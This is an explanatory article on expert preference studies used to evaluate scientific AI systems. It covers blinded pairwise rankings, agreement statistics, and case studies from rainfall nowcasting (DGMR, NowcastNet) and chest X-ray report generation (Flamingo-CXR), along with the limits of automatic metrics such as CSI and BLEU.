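# Expert Preference Studies for Evaluating Scientific AI

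## What an expert preference study is and when one is needed

An expert preference study is an evaluation in which practitioners of a field compare or grade outputs without knowing which system or person produced them. Researchers use these studies to judge AI systems that forecast the weather, answer doctors' questions, write papers or prove theorems.

In a hypothetical expert preference study, a forecaster at a regional weather office compares three rainfall maps of a recent storm with the radar record. The maps are labeled only A, B and C. One comes from the model the office has used for ten years, and the other two come from AI systems. The forecaster ranks the maps from best to worst, then moves on to the next storm, where the letters stand for the systems in a different order. After a dozen forecasters have ranked the maps for sixty storms, someone uses the key to identify the systems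 and counts how often each was preferred.

The evaluators in *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a paper on software that writes academic survey articles, followed nearly the same procedure. They read and ranked complete manuscripts, labeled A, B and C for computer science topics and A and B for other topics. The researchers changed the labels from topic to topic and stored the key separately. Evaluators could declare a tie only if they saw no meaningful difference in overall quality. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so B, A, C became B over A, B over C and A over C. Combining several experts' rankings this way can produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No cycles occurred in this study, and at least two experts agreed on the result of each of the 72 pairs.

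### The parts of a study

An expert preference study has experts, cases, systems, a baseline, a blinding procedure, a question and an analysis. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) clearly illustrates all of them.

The experts were 149 practising American physicians, who each judged answers in their own specialty. A *case* is one item to be judged, such as a storm, an X-ray or a mathematical problem, together with all the outputs produced for it. In this study, each case was a clinical question with two answers. The main set had 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. The systems were OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

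The *baseline* is what the AI output is compared with, which can be an established method, another model or a human expert's work. In this study, the four systems were one another's baselines. No physician wrote an answer, so the results rank the systems but don't show how any of them compares with a consultant.

*Blinding* means hiding from the experts which system or person produced each output. The survey software removed the vendors' names, formatted both answers the same way and placed them left or right at random. A third of the physicians also saw each answer's citations, and the researchers excluded those ratings from the main analysis because a system's citation habits might reveal its identity.

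The physicians made five judgments about each pair of answers: which was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. Each judgment was a *pairwise comparison*, a choice between two outputs for the same case, which may or may not allow ties. The scale had five steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "about equal" in the middle.

For the analysis the researchers used a win difference,

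(wins − losses) / number of comparisons,

which runs from −100% to 100%. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. The remaining 40% or so were ties, so a system that won fewer than half its comparisons still led by 30 points. Against all three rivals together OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7% on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.4% to 30.8%.

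That result needs some care because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. About half the graders already had OpenEvidence accounts. Its lead was smaller among those without accounts, but did not disappear. The statistician who analysed the ratings had no tie to the company and worked with the systems' names hidden.

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often experts judging the same case reach the same answer, usually corrected for chance. The most common correction is Cohen's kappa, (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected by chance. The correction can make a large difference. Two physicians who saw the same pair came within one step of each other on a five-step scale about three times in four, but kappa, in a version that weights large disagreements more heavily, was only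 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the questions and 0.09 on verifiability.

Repeated judgements from the same expert, or on the same case, also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The *design effect* is the factor by which this repetition increases the variance of a result. With a design effect of 2, a thousand judgements give a result as precise as five hundred independent ones would.

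### Four other ways to evaluate a system

An *automatic metric* is a score computed by formula from an output and a reference, without a person judging the individual output. Metrics cost almost nothing to rerun, so developers use them daily but rarely consult experts.

In a test with an answer key, people make their judgements earlier, when they write the key or marking scheme. Medical licensing questions are a familiar example. Feng and colleagues object that such questions tend to oversimplify the clinical situation, and that a fixed marking scheme presupposes what makes an answer good.

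Popular votes on general chatbots compare answers blind, much as expert preference studies do, but anyone can vote. On LMArena, the best-known site, people write their own prompts, see two anonymous answers side by side, and vote for the better one. Someone who asks about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer is poorly placed to judge which of two confident replies is correct.

A trial that measures outcomes goes further than any of these. Researchers give the tool to some practitioners and not to others, then compare the outcomes for patients, harvests or flood warnings. An expert preference study measures only the expert's opinion of the output.

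One contest can use several of these methods in turn. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI systems that make instructional videos. The first round used an *AI judge*, a model that compares or grades outputs in place of a human expert. Crowd workers then chose between pairs of videos made for a described learner, and the organisers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Ten secondary-school teachers, principals and university professors ranked the finalists. Their ranking decided the contest, and the organisers also used it to see where the AI judge had been wrong.

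### Where the method comes from

Journal refereeing is the oldest precursor of the expert preference study. Ferlier's *Referee Reports* dates the Royal Society's structured system to December 1831, when new statutes let its Committee of Papers consult Fellows "knowing and well skilled in the particular branch of Science" concerned. Unlike in modern blinding, referees knew who had written the paper, and their own reports were kept confidential. Edwin Ray Lankester asked for this confidentiality when he rejected a paper on the morphology of birds, because he respected its author.

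Radiologists introduced independent readings of the same cases. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) compared four kinds of chest film to see which was best for finding tuberculosis. About 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution had all four taken, and five experts read every film. On the standard large film, one reader marked 56 people as suspicious and another marked 100. A third reader missed between 24% and 30% of his own positive cases when he read the other kinds of film, but he was almost as inconsistent on the standard film alone. His first reading of it missed 22% of the cases he called positive on a second reading months apart from the first. When Yerushalmy counted only verdicts shared by at least three of the five readers, the three alternatives performed equally well, each missing 10% of the cases found on the standard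 film. The journal's editorial, *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (Public Health Reports, 1947), attributed the problem to film reading rather than film size.

Medical imaging now routinely uses descendants of that design, called reader studies. *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), a tutorial from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the multi-reader, multi-case form, which accounts statistically for variation among both readers and cases. Unlike an expert preference study, which measures opinion, a reader study usually measures accuracy by scoring clinicians against the patient's true condition.

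Human evaluation of generated text goes back at least to early machine translation. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (ALPAC, 1966), 36 trained raters scored sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. They knew that some of the translations were by machines, but not which ones. Each rater scored 144 sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. They then read the original sentence, or a careful translation of it, and scored how much information it added to the test sentence. More added information meant a less faithful translation. Raters who didn't know Russian gave the human translations intelligibility scores between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations scores between 4.73 and 5.72.

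Meteorologists adopted the method because they distrusted their existing forecast scores. *Subjective Verification of Numerical Models* (Kain, Baldwin and colleagues, 2003) describes a seven-week programme in Oklahoma in 2001. Teams of forecasters and model developers rated their confidence in each model's forecast from 0 to 10, and the next day rated the same forecast against radar and surface reports. The teams were not blinded to which model they were rating, and many forecasters were more familiar with some models than with others.

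### When it is worth the cost

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit. The 1966 translation raters needed an hour of training and three 90-minute sessions, and many invitations to the physicians' survey went unanswered. Three circumstances can justify using experts anyway.

Some tasks have no single right answer. *LiveFigure* (2026) is about software that draws scientific illustrations. There are many good ways to draw the same result, so evaluators compared pairs of figures for visual quality, clarity and adherence to plotting standards. Two quite different research papers on the same data can also both be sound, so in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), fifteen domain experts graded manuscripts from four AI research systems on seven qualities.

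An expert study is also worth running when the available metric rewards the wrong thing. The Oklahoma forecasters rated two versions of one weather model, an operational one and an experimental one that produced finer and more intense patches of rain. Over 34 forecasts from the later of each day's two runs, the experimental version averaged 6.35 and the operational version 4.91. But the operational version did somewhat better on the equitable threat score, a standard metric that measures the overlap between forecast and observed rain after allowing for hits due to chance. Kain and colleagues explain that this score favours smooth forecasts, because a small, sharp storm forecast slightly out of place counts as wrong twice, once where rain fell but wasn't forecast and once where it was forecast but didn't fall. Since the experimental model was already popular with forecasters, some of their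 preference may have been loyalty, which blinding would have tested. The same concern about metrics has since led researchers to have forecasters judge AI rainfall forecasts and radiologists judge AI-written X-ray reports.

The remaining reason to run an expert preference study is to find out whether answers are useful to practitioners. A cardiologist is well placed to judge, at least as a first approximation, whether an answer would help cardiologists decide on treatment.

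Asking experts for their preferences wastes their time and adds noise when a measurement or a formal check can settle the matter. For example, a thermometer reading shows which of two temperature forecasts was closer. Similarly, a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so an expert only needs to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. But for proofs in ordinary prose, projects such as First Proof use blind referees, as Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*.

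In some intermediate cases, a fact exists but nobody knows it yet. Yerushalmy called his version of this problem a vicious circle, because to compare the films he had to know who showed signs of disease, and he could only learn that from the films. Experts can then stand in for the missing measurement, but researchers should ask them what is true rather than what they like.

### Truth, usefulness and presentation

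An expert may prefer an output because it is accurate, useful or well presented, and a ranking alone does not show which. The forecaster in the invented case might have ranked map B first because its rain fell where the radar showed rain, because it would have prompted a flood warning in time, or because its crisp edges looked like a real storm.

Meteorologists have drawn part of this distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness: consistency (how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement), quality (how well it matches what was observed) and value (how much it benefits people who act on it). Brooks and Doswell (1996) also count losses to users under value. Quality and value can easily differ. For example, a correct forecast of a dry day that everyone expected has high quality but almost no value.

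The physicians' ratings of accuracy and clinical utility also differed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly equal on accuracy, with win differences of −1.5% and −2.1%, but on clinical utility Claude scored −13.7% and Gemini 3.5%. Asking only "which answer is better?" would have combined the two criteria in unknown proportions.

Presentation is harder to isolate. In the 1966 experiment, intelligibility and fidelity were almost perfectly correlated, so a rater who judged only style would have ranked the translations correctly. Modern systems, however, write fluently whether or not they are right, and the untrained evaluators in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tended to focus on surface fluency unless directed to something else.

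Studies of general users support the same conclusion. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 128,000 votes cast on Arena (also known as LMArena) in 2024 and 2025, with another AI model grading each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most overall, and a typical user picked an answer graded 7 over one graded 3 in 73% of cases. But accuracy had a weak effect near the top of the scale, where a perfect answer beat an otherwise identical one graded 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found something similar in ratings that 1,396 people gave in 2023. Features they had not been asked about, such as length and formatting, were linked to their ratings at least as strongly as rough textual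 measures of the qualities they had been asked about.

Answer length can also influence specialists' judgments. Feng and colleagues found that when a system's answer was the longer one, it won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost, and this held for every system. The specialists may have favored length itself, or the longer answers may have contained more correct detail; the study could not separate the two explanations. Ratings of source quality depended much less on length.

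Asking separate questions helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, judging the correctness of the criticisms separately from their significance and supporting evidence. All three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the lowest-rated human reviewer, but none differed from that reviewer in correctness by a statistically reliable margin.

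A preference is also only relative. An expert can choose the better of two wrong answers, and "about equal" may mean that both are right or that both are useless. Arena lets its users reject both answers, and they did so in 15% of the votes that Fradkin and colleagues studied. Many studies therefore need a *correctness verdict*, an expert's judgement of whether an output is right or wrong, recorded separately from preference.

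An expert's judgment of an answer is only as reliable as their ability to check it. In Oklahoma, the teams' confidence in individual forecasts was almost unrelated to the marks they gave them the next day, after seeing the weather. Checking is harder with a *superhuman assistant*, a system that does better work in some field than the experts judging it. Those experts may still be able to tell which of its answers is clearer or easier to act on, even when they can no longer tell which is true.

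## What experts notice that automatic scores miss

Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) asked 56 meteorologists at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, to rank forecasts of heavy rain. Their study, *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, published by the AI company DeepMind and the Met Office, also scored the same forecasting systems with standard automatic metrics. Two of the systems did about equally well on the most familiar of those metrics, but the meteorologists strongly preferred one of them.

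### The rainfall study

*Nowcasting* is detailed rain forecasting for the next two hours. Flood-warning services, air traffic controllers and emergency planners depend on it. Conventional weather models, which solve physical equations for the atmosphere, do badly over such a short period, partly because they need time to settle after each start. Forecasters therefore use radar, which in the UK produces a new rainfall map every five minutes on a grid of one-kilometre squares.

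The meteorologists compared three systems that predict how these maps will change. PySTEPS, an established program, uses recent radar images to estimate how the rain is moving, then projects it forward with random variations in motion and intensity. The axial attention model is a neural network that predicts the rain in each grid square separately. DGMR, the new system, takes the last 20 minutes of radar and generates a sequence of maps for the next 90 minutes. It can generate many different sequences from the same radar data.

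The developers trained DGMR alongside two other neural networks that learned to distinguish its output from real radar. One took single maps as input, which discouraged blur, and the other took sequences, which discouraged sudden jumps. The training objective also penalised differences between the average of DGMR's forecasts and the observed rain in each grid square. The developers used radar from 2016 to 2018 for training and kept 2019 for testing.

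The Met Office's chief meteorologist, who was independent of the research team and ranked no forecasts, chose 141 days in 2019 with medium or heavy rain. An algorithm then searched the radar maps from those days for the region, 256 km across, where the largest share of grid squares exceeded 5 mm an hour for medium rain or 10 mm an hour for heavy rain. The pool of storms contained 2,126 events.

All 56 participants worked in the Met Office's round-the-clock operations centre, where they interpreted forecasts and prepared guidance and warnings. They received no extra pay, and the researchers assured them that the study was not a test of their skill. After three practice trials, each meteorologist ranked the forecasts for ten medium-rain and ten heavy-rain events, a set that differed from person to person. Finally, everyone ranked the forecasts for the same three events, which the chief meteorologist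 had picked because they were difficult.

For each event, the form showed a radar map from the start of the forecast, the rain that radar observed 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, and three unnamed forecasts in random order. The meteorologists gave one ranking that combined their opinion of "accuracy and value". Because they could see the observed rain, their task was closer to grading past forecasts than to deciding during a shift which forecast to trust.

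DGMR came first in 89% of the judgements on medium rain (95% confidence interval 86% to 92%) and 90% of those on heavy rain. On the shared events, 93% of the meteorologists ranked it first for showers over eastern Scotland, and 73% did so for each of the other two, a decaying band of intense rain and rain circling a low-pressure area. They found the last of these a close call between DGMR and PySTEPS. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021), the April 2021 preprint, reports slightly different figures of 88% for medium rain and 89% for heavy rain.

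The researchers then chose a fifth of the participants at random for interviews, and ten meteorologists explained their rankings in person, all answering the same scripted questions. They complained that PySTEPS put rain in the wrong places and made it too heavy. They said the axial attention model covered roughly the right area, but its maps were "too bland" and "blocky". They liked how DGMR outlined the rain area and thought it best captured the size and intensity of individual storm cells. Those who had ranked another system first said that DGMR let heavy rain fade by 90 minutes and had trouble with isolated showers.

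Ravuri and colleagues conclude from the interviews that visual realism did not sway the meteorologists, who weighed location, extent, motion and intensity. The interviews are weak evidence for this, because they rely on ten people explaining their own earlier choices, and people often don't know what influenced them. The PySTEPS result is better evidence. PySTEPS maps contain about as much fine detail as real radar, yet PySTEPS and the axial attention model together were ranked first only about a tenth of the time. The meteorologists were therefore not simply choosing sharp maps, though a subtler kind of realism could still have influenced them.

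### How a blurred forecast gets a good score

The familiar metric in this study is the *critical success index*, or CSI. To compute it, a researcher picks a threshold, such as 2 mm of rain an hour, and compares the forecast with the radar in every grid square. A square is a hit if both exceed the threshold, a miss if only the radar does, and a false alarm if only the forecast does. The index is

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

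A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no hits scores 0. Squares correctly forecast as dry don't count, which matters because about 89% of the squares on UK radar maps contain no rain. The equitable threat score from the Oklahoma programme is the same ratio corrected for chance.

For example, suppose a storm passes over a four-by-four grid of squares. It drops 8 mm of rain an hour on the four squares in the north-west corner and leaves the rest dry. The table gives the scores of four possible forecasts, with hits, misses and false alarms counted at the 2 mm threshold.

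| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI at 2 mm | CSI at 8 mm | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same storm, 1 km too far east | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 256 |
| The same storm, 2 km too far east | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 512 |
| 2 mm an hour over the whole block | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0.25 | 0 | 192 |
| No rain | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 256 |

The storm placed 2 km too far east has the right size, shape and intensity. But its CSI is zero, the same as for a forecast of no rain, and its squared error is twice that forecast's. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*, and it lowered the sharper model's scores in Oklahoma. The blurred forecast avoids misses by predicting light rain everywhere. Someone responsible for flood warnings would probably prefer the displaced storm, because it at least warns of a downpour nearby.

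A model trained to minimise squared error also learns to blur. Suppose the radar shows that the storm will hit one of the four corners of the block, each equally likely. The average of the four possibilities is the blurred forecast of 2 mm an hour everywhere, which has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast. In *StormDiT*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) say this averaging is why such models smooth away extreme rain.

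Now suppose four such storms occur, and a sharp forecast that picks a corner at random each time is right once. It gets 4 hits, 12 misses and 12 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.14. The blurred forecast gets 16 hits and 48 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.25. Both forecasts use the same knowledge of the storm, so the difference in CSI comes entirely from how they express uncertainty. At the 8 mm threshold, the sharp forecast scores higher, because the blurred forecast never reaches 8 mm and scores zero.

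Meteorologists have devised scores that are more forgiving about location. The *fractions skill score*, which the preprint also reports, compares the share of rainy squares within a neighbourhood. For a single neighbourhood it is

1 − (F − O)² / (F² + O²),

where F is the forecast share and O the observed share. If the whole block is one neighbourhood, the storm placed 2 km too far east covers a quarter of it, just as the real storm did, and scores 1. At the 2 mm threshold the blurred forecast covers all of the block and scores 0.47. This formula captures some of what a forecaster sees at a glance, but the researcher has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. With a large enough neighbourhood, a storm over the wrong town also gets full marks.

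### The scores beside the rankings

Ravuri and colleagues used several automatic metrics besides the CSI. The *power spectral density* measures how much of the variation in a rainfall map occurs at each spatial scale, so a blurred map has too little variation at small scales. The *continuous ranked probability score* applies to an *ensemble*, a set of alternative forecasts from the same starting point. The score is the average distance between the forecasts and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better. The researchers computed it for single grid squares and for larger areas.

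| Measure | PySTEPS | Axial attention | DGMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical success index | Lowest | Similar to DGMR | Similar to axial attention |
| Fine detail at 90 minutes | Close to radar | Like radar coarsened to 16 km | Close to radar |
| Probability score over larger areas | Strong | Weakest | Strong, and best for maximum rain |
| Meteorologists' first choice | Rarely | Rarely | 89% and 90% |

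Only DGMR did well on both the CSI and the power spectrum. The axial attention model was about as good as DGMR on the CSI, and PySTEPS was level with it on the power spectrum. This fits the interviews, where the meteorologists faulted PySTEPS for location and the axial attention model for structure. They seem to have wanted both to be right in the same map. For the Scottish showers, the preprint describes the deep learning models' scores as similar, yet 93% of the meteorologists put DGMR first.

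An experiment in the preprint supports the same explanation. The developers retrained DGMR without the two networks that compared its output with real radar, leaving only the penalty for errors in individual grid squares. This variant had the best CSI of all those they tried, so a team that selected models by CSI alone would have chosen it. But it also had much worse probability scores and lost the realistic pattern of detail. With the two networks and no grid-square penalty, DGMR was about as accurate as a forecast that leaves the rain where it is, though a team that selected models by realism alone might have chosen this version.

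Ravuri and colleagues say that standard metrics and expert judgements are not reliable guides to each other. That is true of any one metric in the study, but less clearly true of the metrics as a group. The researchers also estimated each system's economic value with a simple model of someone deciding whether to act on a forecast, and DGMR came first there too. Someone who had read all of the scores carefully could have guessed the winner. The meteorologists showed how much the differences mattered to people who use such forecasts, which the developers could not have learned from any of the scores.

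### What the meteorologists could not judge

Each meteorologist saw one DGMR forecast per event, although the system's main advantage over many earlier neural networks is that it can produce an ensemble of forecasts. If 30 of 100 forecasts in an ensemble show heavy rain over a town, a forecaster can read this as a 30% chance. That figure is trustworthy only if the ensemble is *calibrated*, meaning that heavy rain follows about 30% of the time when the ensemble gives it a 30% chance. Even an experienced forecaster can't check this from a single map, because it takes many forecasts over many days.

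DGMR had such a weakness. One standard check ranks each observation among the ensemble's forecasts and counts how often it takes each position. In a well-calibrated ensemble, all positions should be equally common. By this check, the preprint's DGMR ensembles were *under-dispersed* compared with those of PySTEPS, meaning their forecasts were too similar to one another. In the published paper, the researchers widened the ensembles by feeding the model more varied random inputs and multiplying the initial radar map by a random factor. Calibration then matched or beat that of the other systems. But the meteorologists had ranked forecasts made without this correction, so they gave about 90% of first places to a version of DGMR whose ensembles were too narrow.

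The rankings also covered a narrow range of weather. According to the preprint, the medium-rain events belonged to the top 10% of rain events and the heavy-rain events to the top 1%. This makes sense for a study about warnings, but it leaves out drizzle, dry days and most false alarms, so the rankings would hardly have shown whether a system often forecast downpours on days that stayed dry. The automatic metrics covered 66,851 examples from 2019, more than any group of experts could look at, and the researchers could check the results for different types of rain and repeat the whole analysis on American data.

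The Belgian study *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested STEPS, the method behind PySTEPS, and LDCast, a generative model from *Latent diffusion models for generative precipitation nowcasting with accurate uncertainty quantification* (2023). The researchers produced ensembles of 50 forecasts for ten events with convective rain, which falls in showers and thunderstorms, and ten with steadier, more widespread rain. Disagreement within the ensembles was a fair guide to the size of the error at almost all spatial scales, so both systems were nearly well calibrated by this measure.

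Bonte and colleagues then tested whether the forecasts disagreed in the right places. They scrambled the real ensembles so that each forecast kept its original rain intensities, and its differences from the ensemble average kept the same mix of large and small features but in random places. On two measures of spatial skill, the scrambled ensembles scored almost as well as the real ones. The disagreement among the real forecasts therefore indicated reasonably well how large the average forecast's error might be, but gave almost no information about where the error would occur.

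In these tests, a forecaster looking through such an ensemble of 50 believable storms would have been wrong to treat the places where they differed as the places to worry about. Bonte and colleagues also point out that STEPS leaves gaps in its maps where it had no radar data to carry forward. LDCast fills the whole map, so it is harder to notice where it has invented rain.

This result comes from only 20 events and from a version of LDCast that had not been retrained on Belgian radar data. A retrained version might do better, but the researchers argue that most weather offices will use such models without retraining, because it takes time and requires a long archive of data. They describe overall scores and meteorologists' rankings of selected events as necessary first steps, but ones that leave a model's behaviour in different kinds of weather largely unexamined.

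### Later rankings and the state of nowcasting

Two Chinese studies have since repeated the Met Office's procedure on a larger scale. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that combines a generative network with a physical description of how rain moves. The China Meteorological Administration publicly invited senior meteorologists to take part, and 62 of them, from the central observatory and 23 provincial ones, completed the evaluation. Each judged 15 randomly chosen extreme rainfall events in China and the United States, with the systems unnamed and in shuffled order. They ranked NowcastNet first in 71% of cases.

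NowcastNet was built to beat several systems, including DGMR. In the storms that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, with forecasts up to three hours ahead, DGMR's rain faded too quickly and its storm lines lost their shape. The Met Office's meteorologists had already complained about the fading. DGMR's 89% came from a comparison with two other systems over 90 minutes, so it could not show how DGMR would do against a stronger system over three hours.

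In *Nowcast3D*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 160 meteorologists to each judge forecasts for 23 events. Their system uses radar measurements at many heights, while most others flatten the atmosphere into a single layer. Following NowcastNet's procedure, the meteorologists ranked the forecasts both with the rain that followed in view and with only the earlier radar, as they would on duty. Nowcast3D ranked first in 57% of cases when they knew the outcome, compared with 27% for the next best system, and in 51% when they did not.

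The second figure is more relevant to daily work, because forecasters have to judge a forecast before they know what the weather will do. The gap between the two figures is small, for which there are at least two possible explanations. Experienced forecasters may be good at recognising a sound forecast in advance, or the same visual features of the maps may have attracted them both times. Overall percentages can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show whether a meteorologist who chose a forecast in advance still preferred it after seeing the rain. The Oklahoma study did allow that comparison, and its ratings from before and after the outcome was known were almost unrelated.

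People who manage rivers and water supplies also use rainfall forecasts. *Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* points out that developers had consulted meteorologists but had not carried out independent evaluations with these other users. It compares NowcastNet with the High Resolution Rapid Refresh, an American weather model based on physical equations. For rain above 16 mm an hour, NowcastNet had a median CSI of 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the physical model. A reservoir manager might still care more about the total rain over a catchment than about which square kilometre it fell on.

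More recent systems forecast further ahead, but their results still depend heavily on the choice of metric. Sun and colleagues tested StormDiT on 2,624 sequences of heavy rain over China and report a CSI above 0.1 for strong storms throughout a six-hour forecast. On SEVIR, a public storm dataset, a rival system called AlphaPre had a higher average CSI across thresholds than StormDiT (0.326 to 0.314). But at the highest threshold, which matters most for warnings, StormDiT scored 0.130 and AlphaPre 0.055.

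Which weather seems hard to forecast can depend on the metric. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) separately tests the rainiest fifth of events. On these events, the probability scores and a measure of image similarity got worse for every system, while location scores improved. One reason may be that a large, intense storm is easier to follow across a map than to reproduce in detail.

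Researchers still use DGMR as a benchmark, and its expert study is now part of its reputation. *IRENE* (2026), on a nowcasting system for Italy, says DGMR has shown competitive skill "against expert human forecasters in operational settings". If this refers to the 2021 study, it is a misreading, because the meteorologists in that study ranked forecasts of past storms and made none of their own.

### The same problem in radiology

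Automatic metrics for AI-written X-ray reports have a similar problem with wording. They compare the AI's report with one a radiologist wrote for the same image, and older metrics such as BLEU do this by counting shared words and phrases. If the radiologist wrote "there is no pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), the sentence "there is a pneumothorax" shares three of its four words but reverses the diagnosis. "The pleural space contains no air" is correct but shares only the word "no". As with the displaced storm, a sound answer gets a low score because its parts don't line up with the reference.

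Clinical metrics try to compare findings instead of wording. A program called CheXbert reads both reports and records which of 14 findings each one contains. Researchers then calculate an F1 score,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

The critical success index (CSI) equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two scores always rank systems in the same order when calculated from the same counts. Both treat each finding as either present or absent, so a report that describes a small pneumothorax as a large one, or puts it on the wrong side, can still score a hit. RadGraph F1 is more detailed and checks the individual medical terms that a program extracts from the text.

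The direct way to test such a metric is to have radiologists count the errors in a set of reports and see whether the reports with more errors get worse scores. RadCliQ, which came out of this kind of work, combines several existing metrics, weighted to predict radiologists' error counts. It should therefore follow their judgement more closely than word overlap does, at least for reports like those used to set the weights. But it still treats one radiologist's report as the truth. If that radiologist overlooked a nodule and the AI system found it, the finding counts against the AI.

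Different kinds of metric can favour different systems. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, nearly all of chest X-rays. One system, CXR-RePaiR, assembles reports from sentences in existing ones. It had a higher clinical F1 score than systems that wrote their own text, although its BLEU score was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers of another system, M2 Transformer, rewarded it during training for complete and consistent facts, and its CheXbert score rose markedly.

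Most of the studies in the review did not ask people to evaluate the reports. One study, on MAIRA-1, did, and both the manual review and the automatic metrics showed that the system had improved. In another, evaluators preferred reports by Med-PaLM-M, a medical model from Google, to the radiologists' original reports in 40.5% of cases. The model's F1 scores could not have shown how close it came to the radiologists, because the radiologist's report is the answer key and an AI report can never score above it.

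## Choosing the baseline, the cases and the question

When radiologists compare AI and human reports blind, their preference depends on which human report they see, which patients the researchers select and what the form asks. Several research groups have tested AI-written chest X-ray reports since 2023, and their headline figures range from 43% of reports to 97% of sentences. Much of that range probably comes from differences in study design rather than in the quality of the systems.

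### The Flamingo-CXR study

Researchers at Google built Flamingo-CXR by training Flamingo, a general model for images and text, on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. To test it, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues recruited 16 certified radiologists in India (*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, 2023). The intensive care cases came from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from an American hospital, and the other cases came from five centres of an Indian hospital group.

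The radiologists did two tasks without knowing who had written each report. In the first, they saw a frontal X-ray with the AI report and the original report in random order. They chose the more useful report or answered that neither was better, and gave a reason. In the second, they read a single report beside the X-ray and marked the passages they disagreed with. For each passage, they recorded whether the finding, its location or its severity was wrong, and wrote a replacement. They also judged whether the error was clinically significant, meaning it could harm the patient or affect treatment. Two radiologists judged each case.

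Tanno, Barrett and colleagues published the final results in a medical journal two years later, in *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2025). At least half of the panel judged the AI report better than or equivalent to the clinician's in 56.1% of the intensive care cases and 77.7% of the inpatient and outpatient cases. The figure was 94% for inpatient and outpatient cases with no relevant abnormality.

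The error marks are less favorable to the AI. Across the inpatient and outpatient cases, 47.6% of the AI reports contained clinically significant errors, compared with 38.8% of the human reports. Both reports contained such errors in 24.8% of cases, only the AI report did in 22.8%, and only the human report did in 14.0%.

The AI could make serious errors more often than the clinicians and still do well in the comparison, because ties counted in its favour. If the panel had cared only about whether a report contained a significant error, it would have judged the AI report at least as good in 77.2% of cases: the 24.8% where both reports had one, the 14.0% where only the human report did, and the 38.4% where neither did. The panel actually judged the AI report at least as good in 77.7% of cases. The match may be a coincidence, since radiologists care about more than significant errors, but it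 is a good reason to collect correctness verdicts as well as preferences.

### The baseline

The original clinical report is the usual baseline, because it already exists and represents the care patients receive now. But its writer and the AI don't work from the same information. In the Flamingo-CXR study, the radiologists who wrote the original reports had the patient's history, earlier scans and an image of about four megapixels, while the model had only the current image, reduced to one megapixel.

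Clinical reports also contain mistakes. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed MAIRA-X to draft chest X-ray reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), radiologists checked its drafts alongside the original clinical reports and found at least one error in about 15% of the originals.

A system can do well against one hospital's reports and badly against another's, so a comparison at one site may not predict the result at another. In the Flamingo-CXR preprint, radiologists marked an average of 0.12 errors in each AI report and 0.15 in each human report on abnormal Indian cases. On abnormal American cases, they marked 0.41 in each AI report and 0.13 in each human report. Human reports had similar error rates in both countries, so the reversal came mainly from the AI doing much worse on the American X-rays. Tanno and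 colleagues point out that the American reports are more detailed and less formulaic, which may make them harder for a model to imitate.

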